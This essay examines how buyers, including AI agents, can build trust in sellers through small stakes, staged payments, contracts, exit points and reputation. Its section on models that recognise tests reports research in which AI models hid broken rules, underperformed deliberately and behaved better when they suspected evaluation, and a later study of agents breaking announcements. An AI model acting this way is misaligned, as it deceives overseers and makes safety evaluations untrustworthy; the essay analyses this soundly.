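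The theory predicts some of this. In the equilibrium that Kartal and colleagues describe in most detail, a self-interested receiver returns the first low trust with probability 3/11. A return raises the sender's estimate of the probability that the receiver is trustworthy from 0.125 to about 0.34. To learn more, the sender has to move on to medium trust, where a self-interested receiver defaults. Senders who followed this pattern earned more than those who used other strategies, and those who opened with high trust earned the least.

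Senders should have gained from small steps in all four pairs, but they gained significantly only in the riskiest pair. One reason is that receivers tended to be more trustworthy in the all-or-nothing games. A receiver who is shown high trust in the first round faces the same choice in both versions, yet receivers returned that trust more often when the sender had no smaller option.

Kartal and colleagues offer two explanations. Receivers may infer from frequent testing that default is normal and that nobody expects better of them, which weakens their wish to cooperate. Alternatively, the small steps may help players see where their financial interest lies. The gap also grew as players gained experience, so it may come from differences in how receivers were treated in earlier matches. Whatever its cause, the gap weakens the argument that a sender can ignore the options it doesn't need, because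 the receiver may respond to the sender having them.

### Choosing how to split the stakes

Kartal and colleagues fixed the levels of trust in advance, but Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), in *Starting Small*, let the players set the stakes themselves in a two-round game. The players divide a total stake of 10 tokens between the rounds. In each round, each player either keeps that round's tokens or gives them to the other player, which triples them. If the first round is for 4 tokens, each player can keep 4 or give the other 12, and in the second round keep 6 or give 18. A player always earns more by keeping, but both earn more if both give than if both keep.

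Some people will cooperate if they are confident enough that the other player will, but they differ in how confident they need to be. A small first round makes cooperation less risky, so more people try it, and a good first round encourages them to continue. But if the first round is so small that cooperating risks almost nothing, nearly everyone cooperates and the players learn little about each other. The large second round also becomes more tempting to exploit.

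In an earlier experiment with 110 people and 1,100 games, a computer randomly divided the stakes between two rounds. Joint earnings were highest when about 64% of the stakes were in the second round. Andreoni and colleagues then had 44 people play in pairs. Before each game, both players proposed a split, and the computer used one of the two proposals. Joint earnings were highest at almost the same share, about 66%.

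The players slowly learned to start small. In the first six games, 36% of them left, on average, more than half of the stakes for the second round, and in the last six, 54% did. The average share left for the second round rose from 46% to 56% over twenty games. In a longer session with 22 other people, it rose from 50% to 62% over forty games.

Over the last ten games of the shorter sessions, pairs who chose their own stakes earned about 10% more than pairs whose stakes were set by the computer. Part of this gain came from better splits. The rest may have come from what players learned about their partners from the proposals, since players who could see that their partner had proposed a very uneven split were less likely to cooperate. This second effect is uncertain because, once the analysis controls for the split itself, the difference in earnings is not significant in the most conservative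 of the three statistical tests.

The buyer in the example would choose a similar split if it could use only two stages and wanted to limit its worst loss. If it prepays for four parts and then six, it loses 240 to a seller that defaults at once and 200 to one that waits until the second stage. Splitting the job into three parts and then seven, or five and then five, could cost it 300. The buyer's split matches the experiment partly by luck, because it depends on the job's price and value and leaves out how the seller responds to being trusted.

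An older experiment gives less support to rising stakes. *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust* (Kurzban, Rigdon and Wilson, 2008) compared four versions of an investment game. In one, a person invested in a partner once. In the others, the person invested repeatedly, in amounts that could only grow, could only shrink, or could be chosen freely. The results were mixed, but repeated investment generally produced more cooperation than a single investment, and people who had the choice seemed to prefer building up gradually. This is better evidence for dividing a commitment into stages than for making the later stages larger.

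### When everyone has to contribute

Starting small can also help people who would never cheat each other. *One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 256 people, mostly students in Beijing, played in groups of four. In each period, every member received 20 points and either contributed a fixed stake to a common project or kept everything. If all four contributed, each got back double the stake. If anyone did not, those who had contributed lost their stakes.

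A member who keeps the 20 points here ends with 20 points whatever the others do, so nobody can profit from the others' contributions without contributing. The only reason to hold back is fear that someone else will. Four suppliers would be in the same position if each made one component of a machine that was useless without all four components.

Of the 64 groups, 18 played for the full stake of 14 points in all twelve periods. Another ten did the same but were paid more for showing up, which let Ye and colleagues check whether having more money made people contribute. A further 18 played for 2 points in the first six periods and then for the full stake. The remaining 18 started at 2 points and went up by 2 each period, reaching the full stake in the seventh. In two of the eighteen sessions, the full stake was 12 points. Players knew the current stake but not the later ones.

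In the final period, all four members contributed in 61.1% of the groups whose stakes had risen gradually, 33.3% of those whose stakes had jumped, and 16.7% of those that had started with high stakes and the ordinary fee. Averaged over the six high-stake periods, the gradual groups clearly did better than those that had started high. Their advantage over the groups whose stakes had jumped fell just short of the usual significance level (p = 0.06).

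Small changes in individual behaviour caused much of the damage. In the first period, more than 90% of players contributed at a stake of 2, and about 60% did at a stake of 14. If four people decide independently, all four contribute 66% of the time when the contribution rate is 90%, but only 13% of the time when it is 60%. When the stake jumped from 2 to 14, the contribution rate fell by about 15 percentage points and the share of successful groups fell by about 40, and groups that had failed once seldom recovered.

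In Watson's models, a sudden jump in the stakes is dangerous because a bad partner will wait for it before cheating. Ye and colleagues found that a jump can do harm even when players have nothing to gain by cheating. However, the confidence built in the gradual groups did not last when players moved to new groups at the full stake. In the first period, 86% of players from the gradual schedule contributed, compared with 74% of the others. By the second period the difference had gone, and the players from the gradual schedule had earned no more than the others.

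### From students to software

The threshold calculation needs only the payoffs, the chance of another round and the share of trustworthy partners, so it works for AI agents as well as for students. The share is hard to estimate, though. Kartal and colleagues told senders how many of the receivers were computers and what those computers would do, but a buyer choosing a seller from a public registry has no such information. If many of the sellers are copies of one model with the same instructions, they may all be honest or all be dishonest, and the buyer could then learn about every copy from a single test. But an operator running all the copies would have a strong reason to make sure the first one tested passed.

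Software can reduce how much honest partners lose when the other side is cautious. In the repeated version of the ten-part job, the honest seller lost 180 because a single part took the place of a whole job. If an AI agent can deliver one part in a minute and the buyer can check it as quickly, the rest of the job can follow the same day, and the honest seller loses almost nothing. This favours starting small at higher levels of honesty than in the student experiment. However, a dishonest seller can also pass such a test quickly and at little expense.

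The findings that depend on human feeling are less likely to carry over to programs. A program that maximises profit will not take offence at a test or become afraid when the stakes jump, and its operator can instruct it to start small instead of letting it learn to over twenty games. A language model trained on human writing might react more as the students did. The computers in Kartal's sessions followed fixed rules, so their behaviour doesn't show how a language model would react. Experiments with language models are better evidence.

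Patience could matter more than any of these differences. The students in the receiver's role had a strong reason to default early, because a point in the next round was worth only half a point now. With the baseline payoffs, a receiver who valued a point in the next round at more than about 0.58 points now would earn more by returning high trust indefinitely than by defaulting once. An AI agent could easily be that patient, and would then behave well at high stakes out of self-interest alone, but only if it could not default and then find new buyers under another identity.

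## What good behaviour under safeguards reveals

When a seller completes a stage, the buyer receives part of the work and some evidence about the seller. The value of that evidence depends on what a dishonest seller would have done in the same position.

### Updating on a clean stage

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows how far the buyer's estimate should move. The odds of honesty after a clean stage are the odds before it multiplied by

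(chance that an honest seller delivers) / (chance that a dishonest seller delivers).

In the example, the best estimate of the probability that the seller is honest is 0.55, which gives odds of 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2. Suppose honest sellers deliver 98% of the time, failing only by accident, and dishonest sellers deliver 80% of the time to appear honest. One clean stage then multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2, and raises the estimate to 0.60. If dishonest sellers deliver only 20% of the time, the ratio is 4.9 and a clean stage raises the estimate to 0.86.

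Prepaying a whole job breaks even at 0.6, so whether the buyer can drop its safeguards depends on the rate of imitation. At 80% imitation, the buyer's range of 0.4 to 0.7 becomes 0.45 to 0.74, which is still inconclusive because it includes values on both sides of 0.6. At 20%, the range becomes 0.77 to 0.92, so prepaying is favoured throughout. A buyer will rarely know the rate. If it thinks 80% and 20% are equally likely, it should use the average, 50%, which gives an estimate of 0.71.

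When dishonest sellers often imitate honest ones, failing a stage is stronger evidence than passing one. At 80% imitation, a dishonest seller is ten times as likely to fail a stage as an honest one, so a single failure lowers the estimated probability that the seller is honest from 0.55 to 0.11.

The same ratio can be applied again after every clean stage only if dishonest sellers decide afresh at each stage whether to cheat. In that case, at 80% imitation, nine clean stages would raise the estimate to 0.88. If instead one in five dishonest sellers cheats at once and the other four plan to wait for the last stage, only the first clean stage is evidence of honesty, and after nine the estimate should still be about 0.60.

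A clean stage is also better evidence that the next small stage will go well than that the seller is honest. If the buyer orders another part for 60 and dishonest sellers still imitate honest ones 80% of the time, the part will arrive about 91% of the time. The buyer can reasonably order it, even though the same record does not justify prepaying 600.

### Small stakes and weak evidence

Low stakes limit what the buyer can lose, but they also make delivery weaker evidence that the seller is honest. A dishonest seller that delivers a part priced at 60 passes up a gain of only 40.

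Suppose, for simplicity, that the share of dishonest sellers that default rises in proportion to the payment, from none at 0 to all at 600. The table shows what a buyer that starts at 0.55 should believe after a clean trial.

| Payment at risk in the trial | Dishonest sellers that imitate | Estimate after a clean trial |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90% | 0.57 |
| 120 | 80% | 0.60 |
| 300 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 480 | 20% | 0.86 |
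| 600 | 0% | 1.00 |

A trial that would fully settle the question exposes the buyer to the loss it wanted to avoid. A one-part trial is safe, but its result would not change the buyer's decision, because at 0.57 the buyer would still refuse to prepay a later job.

If the buyer plans to prepay a second whole job after a clean trial, the best trial under these assumptions is about seven of the ten parts, for 420. The trial and the second job together are worth about 178 to the buyer after overhead. If the buyer instead paid for all seventeen parts one at a time and stopped at the first failure, it could expect at least 235. When inspections are cheap, the buyer does better to keep paying in stages than to prepay on the strength of a clean trial. Evidence from the trial matters when safeguards are expensive or will eventually end.

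### Performance under a binding contract

Contracts raise the same conflict more sharply, because they can protect the buyer well while preventing it from learning anything about the seller's integrity. If an enforceable contract makes default cost the seller more than the 400 it would gain, even a dishonest seller delivers, because delivering is more profitable. Both kinds of seller then deliver about 98% of the time, so the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the estimate stays at 0.55 however many jobs the seller completes.

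A buyer does learn about a seller's ability from deliveries made under an enforced contract, because a contract cannot make an incompetent seller competent. Malhotra and Lumineau's study of 102 disputes between firms, *Trust and Collaboration in the Aftermath of Conflict*, separates trust in a partner's goodwill from trust in its competence for a similar reason. A long record of enforced deliveries may be good evidence of competence.

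*Doing Away with Lawyers*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes an experiment published in 2002 in which Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan tested how people draw such inferences. One person had $8 and could keep it or pass it to a second person, in which case it tripled to $24. The second person could split the money evenly, $12 each, or keep $20 and leave the first person with $4. Passing the money on risked $4 to gain $4, so it made financial sense if the first person thought an even split was more likely than not.

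Participants played four rounds. In one condition, the researchers told the first person that the second had chosen a binding contract. After two rounds, they told the first person that the second had rejected it. Everyone passed the money on under the contract, but only about 40% did once the contract was removed. Among people who never had a contract, about 86% passed the money on at the start, and that share did not fall in the third round.

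Malhotra and Murnighan concluded that binding contracts kept people from treating cooperation as a sign of trustworthiness, which is roughly consistent with Bayes' rule. But if people had simply learned nothing from the contract rounds, trust should have returned to around 86%, where people without any contract began. It fell far lower. One likely reason is that the second person had rejected the contract, which is itself a bad sign. A seller that worked under a contract for two jobs and then refuses to sign for the third might well be planning to cheat. The experiment therefore shows that withdrawing a contract is risky, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having had one.

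Malhotra and Murnighan suggest non-binding contracts as a compromise. An unenforceable promise still makes clear what each side expects, and keeping it is some evidence of integrity because breaking it was possible. But a dishonest seller can break it too, so in the ten-part job, a non-binding promise to deliver would leave a buyer that prepays as exposed as before.

### When controls change the conduct

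The safeguard hides what kind of seller the buyer faces, and it may also make a willing seller less willing to cooperate. Kuwabara writes in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* that a growing body of research has found that devices for enforcing cooperation can weaken people's own motivation to cooperate.

The best-known experiment is reported in Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). An agent with 120 points chose how many to give to a principal, who received double that number. The principal could first set a minimum or leave the choice open. If agents were purely selfish, they would give nothing without a minimum and exactly the minimum with one, so setting one should always have helped the principal.

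Agents gave less on average when the principal imposed a minimum than when the principal left them free. With a minimum of 5, they gave about 12 points when the principal imposed it and 25 when left free. With a minimum of 10, they gave 17.5 and 23. With a minimum of 20, the averages were nearly the same, at about 25 and 27, because the higher floor made up for most of the lost goodwill. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

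Later experiments found a weaker effect. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the tests of the two lower minimums four times with 476 people. Some agents again gave less under control, but usually not enough to cancel the benefit of the minimum. In questionnaires about imaginary workplaces, however, their participants answered much as Falk and Kosfeld's had. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then ran the game with another 228 people for a flat fee, so choices didn't affect anyone's pay, and the hidden costs clearly outweighed the benefits. People seem to resent control more when their pay isn't at stake. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) call the evidence from different countries mixed and suggest that a country's institutions may affect how people react.

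The later results are probably the better guide for a buyer in business, because real money is involved. A modest safeguard may offend some honest sellers, but it will usually still pay for itself. However, it makes sellers' conduct harder to interpret. If the required minimum is 10, a generous agent who takes offence and gives 10 looks the same as a selfish agent who gives 10 because the rules require it. Without the minimum, the selfish agent would have given nothing.

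Buyers can also overestimate what good behaviour shows. Weber, Malhotra and Murnighan (2005), in *Normal Acts of Irrational Trust*, propose that people who depend on somebody ease their anxiety by seeing that person as trustworthy. If this is right, a buyer that cannot easily replace its seller will read too much into a few stages in which the seller behaved well.

### AI models that recognise tests

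A dishonest seller that can tell a test from a real job can imitate an honest one only during tests. Some AI models can tell the two apart to a degree. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to avoid covert actions, such as hiding a broken rule or deliberately doing badly on a task. Across 26 kinds of test, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

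However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the fall to 0.4% may therefore have come from the models getting better at noticing tests, and the rate in real use could be higher.

Suppose a dishonest seller delivers whenever it recognises a test and otherwise delivers 20% of the time. If it never recognises a test, a clean result raises the buyer's estimate that the seller is honest from 0.55 to 0.86. If it recognises half of all tests, it passes 60% of the time, and the estimate rises only to 0.67. If it recognises three in four, it passes 80% of the time, and the estimate rises only to 0.60, the same as after an easier test that 80% of dishonest sellers would pass without recognising it.

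### Records that do not carry over

Even a model that isn't trying to pass a test may behave well in one setting and badly in another. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five AI agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do, saw the others' announcements, and then acted. The announcements were not binding, and the agents had instructions to maximise their own outcome.

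When every player in a group was the same model, Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its 1,000 announcements in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must bear a cost or all of them lose, it broke 61.9%. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3% to 96.7% across the games, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10.2% to 98.6%. Claude's perfect record in the first game would have been a very poor guide to its conduct in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

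Early rounds could also mislead. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements in the first round but between 33% and 38% by the fifth. Its private plans gave little warning, since only 4.5% of its broken announcements in that game matched a plan to deceive. In several other games, agents became more honest with experience. Changes in either direction are a problem for a buyer that runs a short trial and assumes the seller will keep behaving the same way.

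Breaking an announcement does not always harm the agents who relied on it. In the Diner's Dilemma, five players split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish, but all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements in this game by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, which benefited everybody. Groups that mixed Claude and GPT at first did the opposite, announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, they announced the expensive dish truthfully, and the trust they reported in one another, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from about 1.3 to 4.0. They had become more predictable, but their earnings had not improved because they were still ordering the expensive dish.

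The agent that judges the evidence may be unreliable too. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) asked three models how much of a $10, $1,000 or $100,000 budget they would entrust to another agent running the same model. With no earlier conversation, Gemini 2.0 invested about 58% of the smallest budget and 33% of the largest. GPT-4o went from 79% to 71%, while DeepSeek-V3 invested 75% of both. Only Gemini became much more careful as the possible loss grew, but the budgets were imaginary, so no model risked a real loss.

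Buyl and colleagues also let the agents chat for three turns first. The chat contained no evidence of how the other agent would behave, but it made models easier to persuade with the same arguments and made DeepSeek invest less at high stakes. Across the different ways of building trust, the trust that models reported in a questionnaire correlated little, or even strongly negatively, with how they invested and how easily they changed their minds. A buyer that uses an AI agent should therefore not ask it how much it trusts a seller. It is safer to record what the seller delivered, at what stakes and under which safeguards, and to calculate the estimate from that record.

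### Making a trial more informative

The buyer learns more from a trial only if honest and dishonest sellers would act differently in it. Making the trial difficult or expensive is not enough. Suppose the buyer demands free samples and then prepays 600 for the job. An honest seller will earn 200 from the job and a dishonest one 600, so the dishonest seller is willing to do more free work, and the demand for samples drives away honest sellers first.

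Random inspections can protect a buyer at little cost, but a clean result is weak evidence of the seller's integrity if the seller expected inspections. Suppose the seller knows that the buyer inspects some parts at random and will end the job if it finds a bad one. Skipping the first of the ten parts would save the seller 40, but if caught, the seller would lose the 180 profit on the other nine. Even a purely self-interested seller will then do the work if the chance of inspection is above 22%. An inspection is more informative when the seller believed that nobody would look.

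The buyer could also place a trial order under another name, as mystery shoppers do. This is cheap for AI agents because a new wallet costs almost nothing, but the seller may suspect a test if the order is unusually small or comes from a wallet with no history. A trial works best when it is a real order of ordinary size and the seller cannot tell which of its customers is deciding whether to trust it with more.

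The buyer can also leave the seller an apparent opportunity to cheat while secretly keeping a way to recover the money. If the seller believes that 480 is at risk, its good behaviour is as informative as in the table's 480 row, though the buyer's real exposure is much smaller. This requires deceiving the seller, and an honest seller that finds out may reasonably object. It also stops working once sellers expect it.

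The last stage of a job can provide good evidence without any deception. A seller that has already received its final payment and expects no further orders has nothing to gain from imitating an honest seller. If it delivers anyway, and only one dishonest seller in five would have done so, the buyer's estimate that it is honest rises from 0.55 to 0.86. By then the job is over, so the evidence is useful only if the buyer unexpectedly has another job to offer. Even then, a seller that turned down a gain of 40 might not turn down 400.

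## Exit points

Paying in stages protects the buyer only if the buyer can stop paying. If the contract required all ten instalments regardless of what arrived, a dishonest seller would again collect the full 600. The ten-stage deal is worth about 163 to a buyer that can stop after a bad part, but would be worth −100 without that right.

An *exit point* is a moment at which a party may leave at a known and limited cost. The contract sets the trigger, which may be a failure, such as a missing part, or the party's own decision to leave for any reason. It sets a notice period, during which the party must keep paying or working, and the cost of leaving, which may be a fee or the loss of money already paid. The contract also settles who keeps unfinished work, who pays for it and whether somebody else may finish it.

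Terms that protect one party usually disadvantage the other. A seller that has turned down other work may want notice before the buyer leaves, but if the buyer must pay for one more part after deciding to leave, a dishonest seller collects two payments instead of one. The seller may also want the buyer to prove a failure before leaving, so a buyer without proof has to keep paying or pay a fee to leave. A right to cancel within a few days burdens the seller less, but it is useless if nobody notices the problem in time.

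### Lock-in and hold-up

Suppose the buyer must spend 150 before the first stage to connect its systems to the seller's, and the connection is useless with anyone else. The table compares the ten-stage deal under different terms, assuming an honesty of 0.55 and a dishonest seller that defaults at once.

| Terms | Buyer's expected value | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer may stop after any bad part | 163 | 0.16 |
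| Buyer must pay for one more part after a bad one | 134 | 0.27 |
| Setup of 150 after the first good part | 81 | 0.25 |
| Setup of 150 before the first part | 13 | 0.52 |
| Buyer must pay all ten instalments | −100 | 0.65 |

If the buyer pays for the setup first, the break-even probability lies inside the buyer's range of 0.4 to 0.7, so the assessment is inconclusive again. The buyer can still stop after one bad part, but by then it has lost 215 instead of 65. Postponing the setup until one good part has arrived recovers much of the value, but only against a seller that cheats early. A more patient seller will deliver the good part and cheat after the buyer has paid for the setup.

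The buyer has to make this decision before it spends the 150 on setup. At an honesty of 0.4, the whole deal is worth −49, so the buyer shouldn't start it. Once the setup is paid for, the rest of the deal is worth 101, so the buyer should continue. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how AI agents can change course during a task, treats the computing and time an agent has already used in the same way. The agent can't recover them, so they don't affect its decision about what to undo.

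The buyer in this position is *locked in* because its investment in the relationship makes leaving expensive. This invites *hold-up*, in which the seller demands better terms after the buyer has invested. Suppose an equally trustworthy seller would do the job for 600 but needs its own setup for another 150. The buyer would rather pay the present seller up to 750 than switch. If there were no other seller, it would pay up to 950, the job's value minus ten overheads, and at that price it would lose 150 overall.

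For about the first half of the job, while at least five parts remain, the seller can demand up to 150 extra. When one part remains, it can demand only 35, because the buyer would rather do without the part than pay more.

A fixed price gives the buyer limited protection if the seller can also leave after any stage, because the seller can threaten to leave. The buyer could ask the seller for a longer notice period once the setup is in place, but an honest seller would then have to keep working for a buyer that might stop paying. A cleaner solution is to spend less on things that only one seller can use. If 100 of the 150 went into a standard connection that the next seller could also use, the deal would be worth about 58 to a buyer that would then hire another seller.

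### Leaving work half done

A buyer that leaves needs the finished work in a form somebody else can use. A *checkpoint* is a saved state from which another worker can resume. If the seller leaves after five parts and a replacement can continue from the checkpoint, the buyer pays 300 for the rest. If the replacement has to start over, the buyer pays 600, and the 300 it has already paid is wasted.

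A dishonest seller may refuse to hand anything over when it leaves, or ask for money to do so, so it is safer to have the seller put its files and notes in the buyer's own storage at every stage. The buyer can then check whether another agent can resume from them, though this check adds overhead to each stage.

The buyer must also withdraw any access it gave the seller, including passwords, payment limits and permissions that the seller passed on to subcontractors. Revoking access too early may cut off work that the seller hasn't yet delivered, but announcing the departure first gives the seller time to do damage. If the seller hands over work regularly, the buyer avoids this conflict and can revoke everything at once. Keys that expire at the end of each stage are better still, since nobody has to remember to cancel them.

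### Undoing completed steps

When the buyer leaves, it wants to reverse the effects of some completed steps. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) deals with the same problem in databases. A long operation can delay shorter ones for hours because it locks the records it uses, so the paper proposes splitting it into a sequence of separate transactions and letting other work run between them. The system guarantees that either all the transactions succeed or *compensating transactions* amend the part already done.

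Suppose the buyer's agent reserves 600 from a budget, gives the seller access to some documents, and promises a customer a delivery date. If the seller then defaults, the agent undoes these steps in reverse order. It tells the customer the date no longer holds, revokes the seller's access, and releases the money. This is the usual order because a later step may depend on an earlier one.

Compensation may not restore the original situation. The customer may already have made plans, and the seller may have copied the documents. A technical example is the disk-deletion procedure at Oxide, a computer company, in which one step marks the disk as destroyed. If the procedure fails later, the compensating step marks the disk as faulty rather than working, because other steps have already made it unusable.

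AI agents have begun to use methods for undoing completed actions. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing harmful tool use, describes two such systems. SagaLLM writes a compensating action for each step when it plans a task, and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions for a separate agent to undo.

Letting a language model work out the recovery is the weak point. SagaLLM relies on a model to find the right compensating action and its inputs, and *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that the model may invent either. Telling an agent to recover is also risky, because each retry lengthens the record and makes a mistake more likely. An agent that restarts may repeat a payment instead of reversing it. Of the 435 works in the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 27 provided any way to roll back an agent's actions.

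### What cannot be undone

The buyer should know before it starts which steps it could reverse. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, call an action reversible if it can be reliably undone, such as changing a file whose earlier versions remain available. An action is compensable if it may leave a loss that the parties can limit and measure in advance, such as deleting too much of a database that has a recent copy. They exclude stolen data, public leaks, irreversible payments and effects in the physical world, and say that such actions need firm approval beforehand. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) likewise requires explicit authorisation for anything an agent cannot compensate.

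Disclosing a secret is the clearest case, because revoking access stops the seller from reading more, but the seller keeps what it has already read. Suppose the job requires a customer list whose misuse would cost the buyer 200. If the seller receives the whole list at the start, a dishonest one can cost the buyer 265 at the first stage, and the break-even probability rises from 0.16 to 0.43. Dividing the list reduces this part of the loss, which dividing the payments does not. If each part of the job needs only a tenth of the names, and each tenth could do a tenth of the damage, the deal is worth about 154 instead of 73.

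Sellers face the same problem when their product is information. A seller can stop work if the buyer doesn't pay, but it cannot take back a translation the buyer has already read.

### Default and a fresh start

Exit points limit what the buyer can lose, but a seller that can leave freely may default and start again elsewhere. The staging calculations for repeated jobs were based on the assumption that a seller that cheated could not find another buyer. A seller with steady work earns 20 a stage. If it can find a new buyer after defaulting, it takes 60 and then earns nothing until it finds one, so honest work pays better only if the search takes longer than three stages. If buyers prepaid whole jobs, the search would have to take longer than three jobs.

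An operator running many copies of a program may not lose even that time, since one copy can work while another looks for buyers.

Frequent exits also change which sellers are looking for buyers. Suppose that 55% of all sellers are honest and that each of them needs a new buyer every ten stages. The rest are cheats that default at once and immediately find another victim, so each needs a new buyer every stage. Only about 11% of new deals would then involve an honest seller. This is below the 16% at which the ten-stage deal breaks even, so the buyer should refuse. If every seller instead took five stages to find a new buyer, the honest share of new deals would be about 33%. The share of honest sellers in the whole population can therefore greatly overstate the chance that the next available seller is honest.

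Making search harder would also hurt buyers. If the buyer could replace each cheat for free with another seller that had the same 0.55 chance of being honest, the ten-stage deal would be worth about 297. If each new search cost 100, it would be worth about 215. If a search cost more than 163, the buyer should give up after the first default.

The difficulty of finding another supplier also affects whether a trial order is worthwhile. An importer in an unfamiliar country may have no quick alternative to a doubtful supplier, so a small trial order can make sense. Where suppliers are easy to find, the importer may do better to drop the doubtful one and look for a more promising one. A supplier that passes the trial has an advantage over newcomers, since replacing it would require another search and perhaps another trial.

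### When anyone can leave without a record

*Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2009) models a society in which cheats can always leave their partners. Strangers meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. After each round, either player can end the partnership and return to the pool of strangers. New partners know nothing about each other's past.

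At least some players in this society must hold back at first. If everyone cooperated from the first round, a player could cheat, leave and cheat the next partner, earning the highest possible payoff every time.

One solution is for every new pair to start with a trust-building period, in which both withhold cooperation for a few rounds but stay together. After that, each cooperates for as long as the other does. A player who cheats and leaves has to repeat the unproductive rounds with each new partner.

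In one of the paper's numerical cases, each player gets 55 a round if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 60, and the partner loses 1. Each player has a 95% chance of surviving to the next round. By the paper's formulas, one round of trust-building is enough to prevent later cheating, but it reduces the average payoff from 55 to 49.6.

In the same case, a mixed society can do better, with an average payoff of about 54. About nine in ten players cooperate at once. The rest cheat every new partner in the first round, then stay and cooperate only if that partner cheated too. Those who cooperate at once are sometimes exploited, but the risk of meeting an exploiter next time gives them a reason to keep a good partner. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara do not assume that some people are naturally honest, since all players have the same payoffs and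 differ only in strategy.

The option to leave can increase cooperation. Chen, Zhou and Wang (2022), in *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games*, find that players cooperate much more when they can sit out any round and rejoin later than when they have to play. In their model, however, players who return still face someone who remembers what they did. Exit threatens cooperation when agents can move to new partners who don't know their record.

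Even a little reliable information about a partner's past can help sustain cooperation. Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzuki (2012) added reference letters showing that a partnership had reached the cooperative phase. The letters shortened the trust-building period, and partners were willing to provide them even when doing so lowered their own payoffs. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) shows that observing a partner's behavior in two earlier interactions can be enough to sustain cooperation, even if the same players never meet again.

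### The price of a new name

Records of past conduct help less when a cheat can change its name. *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies a large group in which everyone can see the history attached to each name, but anyone can freely take a new one. A player with a new name looks exactly like a newcomer, so if the group treats newcomers as well as established members, a cheat loses nothing by starting again.

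The group can respond by making newcomers "pay their dues", or accept worse treatment until they have a record. On eBay in the 1990s, a seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but ship to an established buyer immediately.

Honest newcomers pay these dues too. If a share α of the players leaves each round and new ones replace them, the best average payoff that a large group with occasional mistakes can sustain is

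1 − α/(2 − α),

where 1 is full cooperation. If a tenth of the players are replaced each round, the loss is about 5%, and if a fifth are, it is about 11%. The formula holds while fewer than three in ten leave each round. Without mistakes, the group could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any default, but in a large group a single slip would then ruin everything.

In the ten-part job, a newcomer could do the first part unpaid as an entry fee, at a cost of 40. If it then took the next payment of 60 and disappeared, it would be 20 ahead after one stage of work, which is no more than an honest seller with steady work earns per stage. Waiting longer before defaulting would still earn it only 20 per stage. An honest newcomer would earn 140 on its first job instead of 200. If buyers prepaid whole jobs, the newcomer would have to do an entire job unpaid to remove the temptation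 to take the payment and disappear.

If newcomers deliver the first part free, the buyer could be tempted to cheat instead, by collecting a first part from each of ten newcomers and never hiring any of them again. In Friedman and Resnick's model, players meet at random, so an established player cannot seek out newcomers to exploit.

Friedman and Resnick argue that charging newcomers dues that benefit established members is more efficient than starting newcomers at low stakes. Dues paid as a discount move money from one party to the other, while a small trial leaves useful work undone. But almost all of the players in their model respond to the same incentives. Where some sellers will cheat whatever the dues, low stakes also limit the damage, and their comparison leaves out this benefit.

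An entry fee for each name would avoid giving buyers free work, but a fee high enough to deter a wealthy cheat may keep out an honest seller with little money. Friedman and Resnick prefer a certificate that an intermediary issues only once per person in each market. A cryptographic method lets the intermediary confirm that a person has not already had one, without learning which name they use. Newcomers then need not work for free or pay a fee, because a cheat cannot get another certificate. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to the person or firm behind them, since a program can be copied at will.

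### Fresh starts in today's agent registries

ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for registering agents, does not currently provide a record that would deter agents from starting over under a new identity. Xiong and colleagues measured the registries and showed how little an agent would lose by abandoning its identity. They did not follow individual cheats, so their study does not show how often agents default and return.

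Excluding ratings from suspected coordinated accounts, only about 4% of the registered agents on Ethereum, 1% on BNB Smart Chain and 7% on Base had any rating. A new identity therefore looks like nearly every other one, and an agent that refused to trade with newcomers would have to refuse almost the whole market.

Owning many identities is also normal. On Ethereum, transactions that registered several agents at once accounted for 48% of the total, and the largest created 182. The top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents. A large number of identities does not show that the owner planned to cheat, so a buyer cannot treat it as a warning sign. Some platforms register agents for customers. One platform's account on Base received 6,975 identities and passed on 6,909 of them to different addresses.

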